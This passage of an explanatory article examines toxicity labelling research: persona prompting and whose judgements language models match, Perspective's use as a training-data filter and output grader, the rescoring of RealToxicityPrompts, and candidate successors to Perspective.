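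The explanations used in training also came from a model. Lu and colleagues showed GPT-4o how people had voted and had it write reasons for the label and the disagreement. They checked 500 of these explanations and found most plausible, but the annotators had not explained their votes. A model trained on these explanations learns to give plausible reasons for disagreement, which may not be the annotators' actual reasons.

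### Whose judgements do models match?

*Persona prompting* means telling a model to answer as a member of some group, such as a Black woman with a college degree. Developers hope the model's answers can replace those of annotators they failed to recruit.

To test this, we first need to know whose judgements a model matches without a persona. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) examined 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were and how intimate tweets were. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the five possible answers with the answers of human annotators from each demographic group.

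Averaged over the three tasks, the models' answers came closest to those of white and college-educated annotators. They matched men and women about equally well, and the best-matched age group varied. Models trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use, were on average 0.047 closer to white annotators than to Black annotators on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. That gap equals moving about 19% of the model's probability by one step on the five-point answer scale. In an earlier study, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) also found that two commercial models were furthest from Black annotators.

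Personas did not fix this for offensiveness ratings. The table shows how far each group's average rating was from the overall average, and how far the persona moved the instruction-trained models' ratings. Ratings run from 0 (not offensive at all) to 1 (very offensive).

| Group | Real difference | Change caused by persona |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
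| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models gave higher ratings when told to answer as women, although women's ratings were almost exactly average. For Black annotators, the change was in the right direction but about 50% too large. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a persona activates a stereotype of what offends a group. They write that ratings rose for every group named in the prompt, but the table shows small falls for white people and men, which fit the stereotype explanation better than a general rise would.

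The Black persona lowered the models' similarity to Black annotators by 0.074. Exaggeration alone would not have done this, because a model that started at the overall average would have moved from 0.052 below Black annotators' average to only 0.028 above it. The models were probably already rating comments too harshly, so raising the ratings moved them further from people's answers.

A persona can also hide disagreement within a group. Four women rated a comment that called on old, "pseudo-religious" politicians to stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Four people are too few to show what women in general think, but the model gave at most 16% to the ratings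 that two of them chose.

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, got a more favourable result on the toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues. They tested five small models with every combination of eight traits, such as age, religion and politics. Four of the models agreed better with the participants when the prompt included one to three traits. For Mistral, kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323, and for Qwen it rose from 0.157 to 0.294. (This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses.)

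Eight traits allow 255 combinations, and these figures are for the best one. If the researchers chose the best combination on the same ratings they used to score it, some of the gain is luck. No model did best when given all eight traits. A model that had learned how the traits affect people's judgements should not do worse when given more of them. On a separate set of offensive comments, most of the models did best with no persona.

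Models may have to be taught how different groups judge. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 147,297 labels from five datasets, including judgements of offensiveness and chatbot safety. Some versions of the model also received each annotator's age, gender, race and education, some received an ID number for each annotator, and some received both.

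When the model predicted new labels by annotators it had seen in training, the traits helped a little and the ID numbers helped much more. When it predicted labels by new annotators, the traits made almost no difference. To find out why, the researchers separated annotators whose combination of traits was unique from those who shared theirs with others. The traits helped mainly with the unique combinations, so the model had used them to recognise individuals and had learned very little about how groups such as older women judge offensive comments.

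This agrees with the earlier evidence on the ecological fallacy, and it is a serious problem for persona prompting, which is meant to predict the judgements of people who have not labelled anything. The models in these persona tests had at most 70 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models of late 2026 might do better. Size alone is unlikely to be enough, though, because in the tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, larger models matched people better overall but personas helped them no more than smaller ones.

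### Toxicity scores as filter and grader

Toxicity labels affect language models mainly through Perspective. Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used it to filter text for training language models, and 61 used it to evaluate the models, mostly by grading their output. Of the rest, 83 compared it with other classifiers or tested it on labelled data, 50 used it to study online discussion, and 18 were critiques.

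The same annotators' judgements can therefore affect a language model twice:

1. Annotators label comments, and Jigsaw trains Perspective to reproduce their labels.
2. A developer runs Perspective on a large collection of text and removes whatever scores above a threshold.
3. A language model learns from the text that remains.
4. The developer has Perspective score the model's output and reports how much of it is toxic.

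In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". A filter that removes such sentences leaves the language model with fewer ordinary remarks by gay people to learn from. The final test would not reveal this loss, because Perspective would also count such sentences as toxic in the model's output, and a model that never produced them would get a better score.

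The filter can also treat languages unequally. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. With any ordinary threshold, the filter would remove the English insult and keep the Hindi one.

Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training text with Perspective, and Cohere has reported a related method. Filtering removes real abuse, so the harm has to be weighed against that benefit. The review counts papers rather than models, so it is unclear how many language models went through both the filter and the test. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured the size of the effect. If a model trained on filtered text labels comments for a new dataset, Perspective's errors could reach those labels too, but it is unclear how often this happens.

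### The rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings for testing whether a language model continues them with toxic text. Its creators used Perspective to decide which openings were themselves toxic. In 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with a later version of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues report that about 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic openings fell by 49%, which implies a drop from roughly 20,000 to 10,000.

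The newer version of Perspective was clearly more lenient on this text. For every opening that became toxic, 43 became non-toxic, an imbalance that random variation would not explain. The newer version may have been more accurate, since slurs and coded language change and a classifier needs updating to recognise them. But Jigsaw had not numbered the versions, so a researcher could easily compare old scores with new ones without noticing. A language model tested after the update could look safer than an older one only because Perspective had become more lenient.

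The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. When a test counts outputs above a threshold, even an equal fall in every score can change the ranking. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and 12% of model A's outputs score 0.55 while 10% of model B's score 0.9. All their other outputs score close to 0, so model A looks worse. If every score then falls by 0.1, none of model A's outputs count as toxic, but 10% of model B's still do.

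Researchers can at least discover this problem by scoring the same text again, but only until Perspective closes at the end of 2026.

### What is replacing Perspective

Jigsaw has not recommended a successor. Its closure notice mentions "various tools" inspired by Perspective but doesn't name them. Hartmann and colleagues assessed the main candidates and found that none offers both a fixed version that researchers can cite and a clear statement of what it measures.

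Detoxify, the open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, is the easiest to trace because its users can find the datasets behind it. But they lack a full account of who the annotators were and what instructions they followed. According to its documentation, Detoxify tends to score swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". It covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

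OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts content into thirteen fixed categories. The categories show what kinds of content the service looks for, but not whose judgement decides whether a comment belongs in one. Developers call the service by a name that always refers to the latest model, so OpenAI can change the model they are using. Sites and researchers that rely on it could face the same problem as with the RealToxicityPrompts scores.

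Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models built to check content, and anyone can download them and keep a fixed copy. The operator writes a policy into the prompt, and the model classifies each text under that policy. This is an advantage over Perspective because a church forum and a football forum can use different rules, which their members can read. But people who change the prompt rarely keep careful records of each version, so results can still become impossible to compare.

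A written policy also leaves much open to interpretation. A guard model still has to decide what counts as an attack, as a human annotator does when given only a short definition, and its training influences that decision. Publishing the policy therefore reveals only part of the standard the model applies.

Hartmann and colleagues want the developers of any successor to publish its training data, its annotation guidelines, and information about the annotators' backgrounds and beliefs. They also want its score to show how far people agree about a comment, instead of how confident the classifier is. Until such a tool exists, they recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible, and open models with fixed versions otherwise. They recommend that anyone who uses a language model to judge toxicity publish the model's settings and instructions.
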